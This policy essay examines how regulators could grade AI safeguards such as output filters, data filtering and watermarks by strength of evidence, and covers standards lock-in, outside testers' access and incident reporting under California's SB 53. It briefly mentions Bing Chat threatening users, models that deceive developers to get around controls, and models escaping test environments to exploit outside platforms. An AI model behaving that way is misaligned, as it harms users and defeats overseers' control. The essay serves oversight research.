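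Panels that make an exception and strongly recommend something on weak evidence should state the values behind that choice. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* describes a guideline whose panel did this. The panel made some strong recommendations without high-quality evidence because it believed that nearly all patients would accept an extra pill and a small risk of side effects to limit their weight gain. Stating this belief lets readers who disagree see what to challenge. An AI regulator could similarly state how many mistaken refusals it would accept to stop one serious attempt to build a weapon.

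Panels often make recommendations that are stronger than the evidence seems to support. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites earlier studies in which 12 to 50 per cent of recommendations were "discordant", meaning that their strength did not match the certainty of the evidence. Some of these may have been justified by an exception, so the figures are not error rates.

Some World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines make strong recommendations on evidence of low or very low certainty for reasons that are not among GRADE's five exceptions, though the recommendations may still be good. One reason listed in *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* is that a measure is already in wide use without apparent harm, as when WHO recommended letting people who plan to become pregnant manage their own folic acid supplements. Another is that people greatly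 value a measure and it has no known harm, as when WHO recommended investing in rural infrastructure so that health workers have decent living conditions.

Wide use is a particularly tempting reason to recommend an AI safeguard, because it is also why company practices get onto official lists. Wide use can also keep the evidence weak, because researchers have less reason to study a measure that is already everywhere and may have no group without it for comparison. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* notes that guidelines based on consensus typically have weaker evidence and may not match the strength of their advice to that evidence. A list of AI safeguards based on company practice and expert opinion could easily have the same fault.

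### An illustration with three safeguards

The table below illustrates how a regulator might use this method to grade three safeguards. The grades are not an official assessment, and the numbers in the withdrawal conditions are invented. A grade has to apply to a specific claim, so the table covers output filters against biological weapons instructions on closed models, training-data filtering against the same danger on open-weight models, and watermarks on AI-generated images.

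| | Output filters | Training-data filtering | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that it works in tests | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Certainty that it reduces harm | Low | Very low | Very low |
| Cost if it fails | Small and easy to reverse | Lost knowledge that is hard to restore | Misplaced trust in images |
| Recommendation | Strong, for models that might help build a weapon | Conditional, for the same kind of model | Conditional, as one clue to an image's origin |
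| Withdraw or weaken if | Open-weight models give equally useful help in two successive six-monthly tests | Testers can restore the ability in most models for under $1,000 | Ordinary cropping and compression defeat most marks |

**Output filters.** The best filters have withstood long attacks with few drawbacks, and expert attackers now need hours to get past some systems that use them. The certainty that filters resist attacks is only moderate because developers produced much of the evidence, and the UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested. The certainty that filters reduce harm is low because nobody has measured what people do after a filter blocks them.

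The recommendation can still be strong because the possible harm from a model is enormous, while recommending a filter that turns out not to work would do little harm. Anthropic's newer filters cost little to run and rarely refuse harmless requests, and a company can switch a filter off if it proves useless. This is the exception for life-threatening conditions, and it applies only to models whose tests cannot rule out serious help with a weapon. A regulator could not use it to recommend filters against every kind of unwanted content.

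The withdrawal condition has to be something a regulator can observe. The condition in the table is whether blocked people could get equally useful help from a model with no filter. If they could, the filter would prevent much less harm and the advice should become conditional. The regulator might also weaken the advice if filters began refusing more than, say, one in 200 legitimate questions from biologists. "No attack has occurred" would not be a suitable condition, because attacks are too rare for their absence to show much.

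A condition like this could take effect quickly. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones on hacking tasks within months, so a strong recommendation for filters on one model might hold for less than a year, while the same recommendation for its successor remained sound.

Training-data filtering has weaker test results. The certainty that it reduces harm is very low because there is little evidence that its effect survives further training, and because people can use other open-weight models.

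Mistakes in filtering training data are hard to reverse. A developer that removes too much may have to train the model again to restore knowledge that vaccine researchers need. NIST points out that a developer that removes too little and releases the model will have very limited options for rolling back the release or preventing further sharing. The possible harm is as large as it is for output filters, but mistakes have worse consequences, which raises the break-even point, and the weaker evidence widens the range of plausible effects. A regulator could conditionally recommend that developers either filter the data or show that another measure protects the model at least as well after someone retrains it. The regulator should also drop the recommendation if filtered models become much worse at ordinary biology.

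The case for watermarks is weaker still. The UK government described the identification of AI-generated content as a "highly nascent field" in 2023, and fairly simple editing can still remove or forge a mark. There is also little evidence that watermarking some images makes people less likely to be deceived. A conditional recommendation is reasonable because adding a mark costs a developer little, but a forged mark could lead people to dismiss a real photograph.

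A regulator can say much more firmly that nobody should treat an image as genuine just because it has no watermark. The evidence for this is strong, because AI-generated images can easily lack one. The same safeguard can therefore need both a conditional recommendation to use it and a strong recommendation against relying on it for a particular purpose.

Other people could reasonably grade these safeguards differently. Someone who thinks filters are very unlikely to reduce harm might still recommend them strongly because the break-even point is so low. A person who thinks AI gives weapon-makers little help would dispute the size of the harm, and further tests of the filter would not settle that disagreement.

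### Whether companies would follow graded advice

Companies may ignore a recommendation if the government admits that the evidence is weak. A manager who has to cut costs could point to the words "very low certainty" and drop the safeguard. Health panels seem to feel a similar pressure. Concerns about conditional recommendations are a theme in *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines*, and *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* lists greater use of the advice as one reason for panels to add their own judgement to the evidence.

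The objection is stronger for AI than for medicine. A patient who declines a treatment usually bears most of the consequences, so a conditional recommendation can leave the choice to the patient's values. An AI company that declines a safeguard saves money while other people bear much of the risk, so its preference should not be enough to justify departing from a conditional recommendation. NIST's draft offers a better approach, in which developers may use alternatives to its suggested practices but can document them just as fully and explain why they work at least as well. A regulator could ask for the same explanation from any company that departs from a conditional recommendation.

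Companies might also read advice as permission. A developer could install a poor filter, announce that it had followed the government's recommendation, and release a dangerous model. A regulator can make this harder by recommending only filters that have passed a stated test and by saying that following the advice does not make the remaining risk acceptable. NIST warns that its practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. But ungraded lists are at least as easy to misuse, since a company can choose the cheapest items and say that it follows government guidance.

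Overstating the evidence might persuade more companies to adopt a safeguard at first. But it would make the advice harder to withdraw, because the government would have to explain why a measure it had presented as proven did not work. It would also give researchers less reason to test whether the safeguard works.

A government can check how well graded advice works by asking companies each year which recommendations they follow and why they reject the others. If many companies reject a cheap, strongly recommended safeguard without offering a better alternative, the government has a reason to consider requiring it. Their refusal would not justify raising the safeguard's certainty rating, because it is not evidence that the safeguard works.

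## What happens when safeguards become standards too early

A recommendation can become a requirement without any government deciding that it should. If a standards body writes the recommendation into a formal specification, and laws or contracts then refer to that specification, companies may have to keep following it for years after new evidence counts against it. This persistence is called lock-in, and L was its probability in the earlier five-year example.

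### How advice hardens

Suppose a standards committee had liked the test results of Anthropic's first filters against weapons requests and written a standard requiring a separate program to screen every question and every answer in full.

The committee's members would have come from companies, governments and universities that wanted different things, so the standard would be a compromise. Changing it later would mean reopening that compromise, which can take a long time. NIST took almost four years to produce the latest revision of its digital identity guidelines, going through two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments.

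Next, a law or a large customer refers to the standard. A hospital, for example, might require in its contracts that any chatbot it buys conform to it. If the committee later revises the standard, it can't change those contracts, which may name the old edition.

Auditors then turn the standard into a checklist. They check whether a filter is switched on because that is easy to see, while finding out whether it prevents harm could take years. Companies build or buy filters to meet the standard. Once a company has spent that money, it has little reason to support a revision that would let its competitors use something cheaper.

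A company that is sued can also defend itself by showing that it met the recognised standard. Suppose a filter has become useless and costs £100,000 a year to run, but dropping it would add a 1 per cent chance each year of losing a £20 million lawsuit. Dropping it would save £100,000 a year but add £200,000 a year in expected legal losses, so the company keeps it even if its engineers know it does nothing.

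Anthropic's later two-stage design cut the added computation from about 24 per cent to about 1 per cent. It would not have met the imaginary standard, because its more powerful filter checks only suspicious exchanges. To comply, a company using it would have had to run the old filters as well.

### Forced password changes

For decades, organisations made people put numbers and symbols in their passwords and change them every few months. Forced changes are much older than the NIST guidance that people often blame for both rules. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, called them a staple of computer security for over a quarter of a century. The NIST guidance, Burr, Polk and Dodson's *Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (2004), is often dated to 2003 but was still a draft in January 2004. Forced changes made some sense when computers were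 slow. If a criminal needed several months to crack a stolen password file, a monthly change could make the passwords useless before then.

The 2004 guidance added a way to estimate a password's strength in bits, with each extra bit doubling the estimated number of possibilities an attacker faced. An eight-character password that a user chose freely got 18 bits. If the system required capital letters and non-alphabetic characters, that added 6 bits, making the password 64 times as hard to guess by this estimate.

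The federal E-Authentication Initiative set targets for the risk of an attacker guessing a password. At its second security level, that risk could be no more than one in 16,384 over the password's lifetime, according to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005).

Both old rules helped organisations meet this target. If 18 bits means 262,144 equally likely passwords, an attacker can make 16 guesses before the chance of success reaches one in 16,384. With the 6-bit bonus, the attacker can make 1,024 guesses.

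Shorter lifetimes also help passwords meet the target. Suppose an attacker can make 16 guesses every three months. An 18-bit password that lasts a year faces 64 guesses and has a one in 4,096 chance of being guessed, so it misses the target. One that lasts three months meets it, because the target applies to each password rather than to the account the user cares about. But the account is no safer. Four such passwords in a row, each with a one in 16,384 chance of being guessed, still give the attacker about one chance in 4,096 over the year.

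The bonus for mixed characters was also too large. According to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, analyses of leaked passwords showed that rules requiring mixed characters help less than people first thought, because users respond to them predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" if the rule requires a capital and a number, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. Attackers know this and try those passwords early.

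Forced changes are also meant to shut out an attacker who has already learned someone's password. Zhang and colleagues appear to have been the first to measure how well the changes do this. They took the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university and wrote a program that guessed each new password by making small changes to an old one, such as replacing an "s" with a dollar sign or a final 1 with a 2. When run as if by an attacker with a stolen password file, who can test guesses very quickly, the program found the new password for 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds each. An attacker at the login page gets only a few guesses, but the program could still get into 17 per cent of accounts with an average of fewer than five guesses.

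Forced changes therefore kept this attacker out of most accounts, though one who made cleverer guesses might do better. The figures could be too high, because the researchers could study only the passwords they had cracked, which probably left out many of the strongest. They could not test the common complaint that forced changes lead people to choose weaker passwords, because they had no comparable accounts from a system without forced changes.

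NIST reversed its advice in 2017 and made the reversal stricter in 2025:

| NIST text | Rules on mixing character types | Regular forced changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Earn a 6-bit bonus | Make the lifetime target easier to meet |
| 2017 | "Should not" | "Should not" |
| 2025 | "Shall not" | "Shall not" |

NIST uses "should not" to discourage something without prohibiting it, so an organisation could keep forcing password changes under NIST's 2017 text and still conform. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), conforming organisations may force a change only when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. NIST relies instead on length (at least 15 characters if the password is the only protection) and a blocklist of common passwords.

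NIST first reversed its advice on regular password changes seven years after Zhang and colleagues published their results, and it took another eight years to prohibit requiring them. By then, many government and company policies had drawn on the 2004 guidance, and NIST could not rewrite them. In 2022, version 4.0 of the payment card industry's security standard, which shops agree to follow when they accept cards, still offered changing passwords every 90 days as one of two options for accounts protected only by a password.

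This is one case, and it is famous because it went wrong. Other password rules have lasted well, such as limits on failed login attempts, which NIST still requires. But the case shows that a rule can stay in use for decades without anyone measuring its effect, and that publishing a measurement may not be enough to end its use.

### Europe's harmonised standards

The European Union has deliberately made conformity with certain standards a legal defence. Europe's official standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request, turning a law's general requirements into steps that engineers can follow and auditors can check. If the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, any product that conforms to it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*,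 this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the product does not meet the law.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but not using them can be expensive. Makers of some products may assess the products themselves if they follow harmonised standards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, they keep this option for a product containing high-risk AI only if they also apply harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all of the AI Act's technical requirements. A manufacturer with a better safeguard that isn't in the standard might therefore have to pay for an outside assessment that its competitors avoid.

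The regulation also requires the Commission to order further standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those for products such as medical devices. These are supposed to build on the first set, so any mistake in it could carry over to them.

The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, with a deadline of April 2025 (Council of the EU timeline). That month, the standards bodies said the work would run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission set a new deadline of August 2026, when many of the high-risk requirements were due to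 take effect.

In a newsletter, adamleonsmith attributes the delay to complex standards, the limited resources of the bodies that write them, and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large and diverse committee. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work. Under the fast track in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in the consultation can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

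CEN and CENELEC describe the fast track as exceptional and temporary, and they plan to start revising each standard as soon as they publish it. The Commission also reviews each standard before listing it. Even so, a standard with known, unanswered objections could give companies a legal defence until the corrected edition is published.

The July regulation postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late. For uses such as hiring, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

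CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it, according to Digital Policy Alert. Other standards are further behind. The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a draft for consultation in May, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 AI standards under development.

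CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, a quality management standard, as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Such a standard is unlikely to lock in a bad safeguard because it mainly covers how a company organises its work, but a company could also keep excellent records of a filter that does not work.

So far, a law that depended on standards nobody had written has caused Europe more trouble than premature standards have. Companies have at least 16 more months before they must meet requirements that legislators thought necessary in 2024, and standards committees have been under pressure to take shortcuts. The extra time could be useful if researchers use it to find out which safeguards work.

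### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The harmonised standards under way cover high-risk systems, not the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Until a harmonised standard exists for those models, the AI Act lets a provider rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that it meets its obligations. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

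The Code is easier to change than a standard because less depends on it legally. Following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission could previously approve a code formally and make it generally valid across the EU, but the EU removed that power in July on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. The Commission must still monitor whether the Code achieves its objectives and publish an assessment of whether it is adequate.

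The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It gives training-data filtering, input and output filters, refusal training and staged access as examples of safeguards, but leaves the choice to the company. The safeguards must be appropriate and robust enough against attack, given how the company releases the model. The company also has to define in advance how much risk it will accept, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty about how well its safeguards work, including the chance that someone bypasses them.

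A company that knows little about its filter therefore has to be more cautious, and cannot treat the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. This is a sensible way to handle an unmeasured safeguard, and it locks in very little. Its weakness is that each company proposes its own margin. Two companies with the same filter and the same test results could reach different conclusions about whether to release a model, and both could say they had followed the Code.

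Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to challenge such conclusions under the AI Act. It can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require further safeguards, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate models does the most to improve the evidence, because the Commission no longer has to rely on a company's own account of its tests.

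These powers could also turn the Code's examples of safeguards into requirements in practice. A company that fears a fine may install every safeguard on the list, even those that don't suit its model, because following the list seems easiest to defend. The Commission could discourage this by asking for the same test results whether or not a safeguard is on the list.

The AI Act is stricter about marking AI-generated content. Providers must mark their systems' output in a form that machines can detect, although the evidence for watermarks is weak. The July regulation gave systems already on the market four extra months, so the duty has covered them since 2 December 2026. The Act does not prescribe one marking technique, which limits how much could become locked in. But if the Commission finds the voluntary code on marking inadequate, it can impose common rules, which would be harder to change.

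### The case for early standards

Companies' results are very hard to compare without a shared test method, as the prompt injection figures showed. FAR.AI found a more than hundredfold difference in the cost of defeating four models' safeguards, which it could do only because it tested all four under the same conditions. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It lists consistent measurement among the main benefits of standards, along with a common language and consumer protection.

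The hundredfold difference also supports setting a minimum level of safeguards. Careful companies would do much of what a standard requires anyway, so the standard mainly affects companies that would otherwise do least. It could help even if nobody knows exactly how much harm it prevents, because people blocked by one model would have fewer weakly safeguarded models to switch to. They could still switch to open-weight models that the standard does not cover.

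Some safeguards need a standard to work well. If every image generator has its own watermark, a newspaper needs a different detector for each, but it would need only one if they all used a common format.

Refusing to write standards does not prevent lock-in, either. Forced password changes were already close to universal before NIST published its guidance, and a committee cannot withdraw an informal practice the way it can withdraw a standard. NIST's 2025 guidelines at least give employees a clause to cite if their company still forces monthly password changes.

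The main argument against early standards is that AI changes faster than committees can write them. Narayanan and colleagues note that a standard tied to one kind of AI system may not be useful for long, and speakers at their workshops said that American workplace safety rules can take 10 to 12 years to make. Large companies can also spare more staff for committee work than small ones, so a standard may describe what large companies already do. This advantage matters more for a standard that names a safeguard than for one that defines a test, because a small company with a different safeguard can still take the test.

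### Standardising measurement first

One compromise is to standardise how companies measure and report their safeguards before standardising the safeguards themselves. For an output filter, a company might have to report:

- which safeguards were on during the test, and the date
- who attacked the system, for how long and with how many attempts
- how the testers decided that an attack had succeeded
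- what share of harmless requests the filter blocked
- how much computing it added.

Under such a standard, Anthropic could have replaced its first filters with the two-stage design, and regulators would have had comparable figures showing that costs fell. The results would still measure performance in tests rather than harm prevented, but they would make it much easier to notice when a safeguard had stopped working.

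NIST's 2004 password formula was also a measurement, but it added 6 bits to the score of any system that required mixed characters, whether or not attackers found the resulting passwords harder to guess. An organisation could therefore improve its score just by adopting the rule. An AI standard would repeat the mistake if it gave companies credit for having an output filter, rather than measuring what happens when people attack the system, as it should.

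A fixed list of attacks would cause a similar problem, since developers could train their models to resist the attacks on it. The standard could instead specify how testers choose and report attacks, and let the attacks change. Scores from different years would then be hard to compare. If attacks succeed 5 per cent of the time one year and 10 per cent the next, the models may have become weaker or the attacks may have improved. To find out which, testers could run the old and new attacks on the same models for a year. If the new attacks succeeded twice as often on those models, better attacks would explain the whole increase.

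Someone also has to check whether the measurements are useful. Narayanan and colleagues recommend regular checks on whether AI standards are effective, and NIST-supported testbeds for monitoring this. Forced password changes had been common for 25 years before anyone published a comparable check.

The drawback of this compromise is that a company with no filter could report that it has none and carry on. If the possible harm is very large and the safeguard is cheap, a regulator may reasonably decide not to wait. It would then do better to require the safeguard in its own rule, which it can withdraw, than in a standard that others will copy into laws and contracts.

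A safeguard is a better candidate for a standard once its results have held up against several generations of models and attacks. Limits on failed logins have passed a similar test, partly because they limit how many guesses an attacker can make, whatever passwords people choose. Output filters have not yet passed it because their designs and the attacks on them are still changing quickly.

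## Rules that make companies produce evidence

Regulators need to see a safeguard's results to judge whether it has kept working over several generations of models, but developers hold most of those results. A developer knows how many people use its model, how often its filters block a request, which accounts it has closed and what its own testers found. It decides how much of this to publish, and it can usually refuse to let outsiders examine a model before release. Process rules can require developers to collect this information and give it to regulators.

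### Access for outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute has produced much of the independent evidence on safeguards, but developers give it early access to their models voluntarily. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the Institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the Institute. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations could use the model and it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. The Institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model at about the same time. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of the leading models.

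On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the Institute until US officials had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. Both companies declined to comment on the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had clearly withheld Mythos 5.1, but it is less clear whether OpenAI withheld anything or only received the request.

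According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the US government reversed its position in October. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the Institute would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). By 1 December the Institute had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

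The Institute therefore lost access to at least one important model for reasons unrelated to the quality of its tests. A British law could require access as a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could choose not to sell there, and the law could not stop the US government from restricting exports. Regulators in smaller markets may get more from agreements to share test results than from testing every model themselves.

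### What outside testers may publish

Even when a tester gets access, the public may not see the evidence. In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that tests leading AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

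According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they cannot check how METR interpreted it, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

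A related case suggests how much a private version can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private one, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models at the time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

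The number of redactions in a report does not show how much evidence is missing, because a company can leave evidence out without redacting anything. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal staff survey that the report only summarised.

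All of this concerned the speed of research, not safeguards, but a review of a company's filters on the same terms would have the same limits. The reviewer also depends on the company for access. METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. It has said that the practices in its first such review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), would not withstand a developer who tried to manipulate the process. A legal right of access would let a reviewer publish an unwelcome finding without risking its future access.

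### The charge that industry shapes the evidence

Casper and colleagues think selective disclosure is only part of the problem. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them, so other developers could not learn from its mistakes. They also point out that large technology companies write many of the papers at leading AI conferences and have funded or employed most computer science academics. In a 2024 article, seventeen academics asked for a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies.

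If industry dominates the evidence, it might also dominate what regulators read. Tran and colleagues tested this with 40 US federal requests for comment on AI. They started with 13,698 comments, removed the very short ones and the mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of those comments, more than any other group.

Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite themselves. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, only ten were businesses.

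This is good evidence against one version of the charge, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. We can infer little from it about other versions. Trade associations often represent companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so some of industry's evidence may have come from them. Tran and colleagues left out attachments, where a company might put its own data. They counted sources without examining how commenters used them, and a "website" could be anything from a news story to a company's technical report. They also could not measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind.

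Most importantly, a study of what companies submit cannot detect evidence they keep private. A developer that cited nothing could still have excellent data on how its filter performs. Companies can also influence rules through private meetings, the press and lobbying, none of which appears in public comments. For example, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies' lobbying weakened SB 53, California's main law on advanced AI, before it passed.

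### Fifteen ways to get evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives meant to get information from developers, whatever the risk turns out to be. The table sorts them into six groups and adds what a regulator could learn from each about an output filter.

| Group | What would happen | What it could show about a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions (1 objective) | A government institute studies risks and evaluates systems | Whether outsiders can get past it |
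| Basic facts (3) | Developers register models, document their intended uses and report their computing power | Which models might need one |
| Risk assessment (3) | Developers assess risks, have outsiders do the same, and publish plans to reduce them | How it did in tests, and how much the developer relies on it |
| Operation (3) | Developers report on use after release, security measures and shutdown procedures | How it performs with real users |
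| Scrutiny (2) | Governments see the documents in full and the public sees redacted copies; courts may compare developers' documents | Whether other developers do better |
| Tracing and reporting harm (3) | Developers label AI-generated content and report incidents; the law protects whistleblowers | What got through |

Without a duty to document risks, companies may have good reasons not to do so. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can help win a lawsuit against the company. Similarly, if a developer tests its filter and finds a weakness, the test report could become evidence against it, a risk it avoids by not testing. Casper and colleagues want to reverse this incentive. If every developer had to document its risks, and a court could compare developers' precautions, the developer with the least documentation would look worst.

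Compulsory documents would probably work better if courts made the comparison, since a company gains little from a careful report that nobody will compare with anything. But none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 had given courts this role. The European Union had nine of the 15 objectives fully in place and five in part. China and South Korea each had three in full. Canada, the UK and the US each had one in full, a government institute, and Brazil had only proposals.

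The American entry has changed the most since then. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. In Europe, the Commission can now demand documents and test general-purpose models itself, and the duty to mark AI-generated content, which Casper and colleagues counted as partly in place, has taken effect. Britain still relies on its institute and on voluntary access.

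### California's SB 53

SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers has to:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards and checks that they are adequate, and then follow it
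- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and says how far outside testers took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

All covered developers must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The law protects some employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

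SB 53 lets companies choose their own safeguards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. The report is favorable to the law, and some of the report's contributors helped develop the approach. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

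So far SB 53 has produced much more information about companies' procedures than about how well their safeguards work. A developer can comply by publishing a summary of its risk assessment that contains no attack success rate, count of wrongful refusals or figures on use. Some companies publish such numbers anyway, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. But the leading developers were publishing similar reports before the law passed, so it is hard to say how much it has added. *Trust but Verify* leaves open how detailed a safety framework should be and how the state should sort through incident reports.

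The public has learned even less from incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services keeps individual reports confidential, and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophe, as well as loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

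A developer might therefore not have to report that an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, if nobody was hurt. It would not normally have to report that a criminal got past its filter, either. A regulator would learn the most about safeguards from these events, because they happen often enough to be counted.

California may widen the law. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended more incident reporting, compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development, and state baseline standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems,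 and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Auditors could check a company's figures only if the law first required the company to produce them.

### What a useful report would contain

A report on an output filter could be short. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example for one quarter |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Model 4.2 with filter 7, on the website only; filter 8 replaced it on 2 May |
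| Testers' budget | Six outside specialists, 400 hours, £50,000 of computing |
| Failures | Two attacks that worked on most questions, the first after 90 hours; one still unfixed |
| Wrongful refusals | One in 1,500 harmless requests overall, one in 60 from biologists |
| Usage | 900 million conversations |
| Incidents | 55 confirmed cases in which the filter failed and someone got serious help with a crime |

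A regulator can see from the first row that nobody tested the filter on the developer interface and that the company has already replaced it. The regulator can use the second row to judge how hard the testers tried. An average refusal rate would have hidden the trouble the filter causes biologists, who may be the people it is most important not to block. The company should also identify the unfixed attack to the regulator, but not to the public.

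The last two rows give a rate of about one known incident per 16 million conversations. This rate counts only known incidents, so a company that does not look for them will report none. If the company reports how it found each incident, a regulator can estimate how many it missed using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose the company's own monitoring found 40 of the 55 incidents, police and outside researchers found 25, and ten were on both lists. The monitoring caught ten of the 25 incidents outsiders knew about, or 40 per cent. If it caught 40 per cent of all incidents, the true number is 40 / 0.4 = 100, so 45 went unnoticed. This assumes the two lists are independent. If blatant cases are more likely to appear on both, the true number is above 100.

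Now suppose the company improves its monitoring. Next quarter it finds 60 incidents, outsiders again find 25, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is still 60 × 25 / 15 = 100, but the company reports 70 incidents (60 + 25 − 15) instead of 55. A regulator who took the higher count as a sign of deterioration and punished the company would be punishing it for better monitoring.

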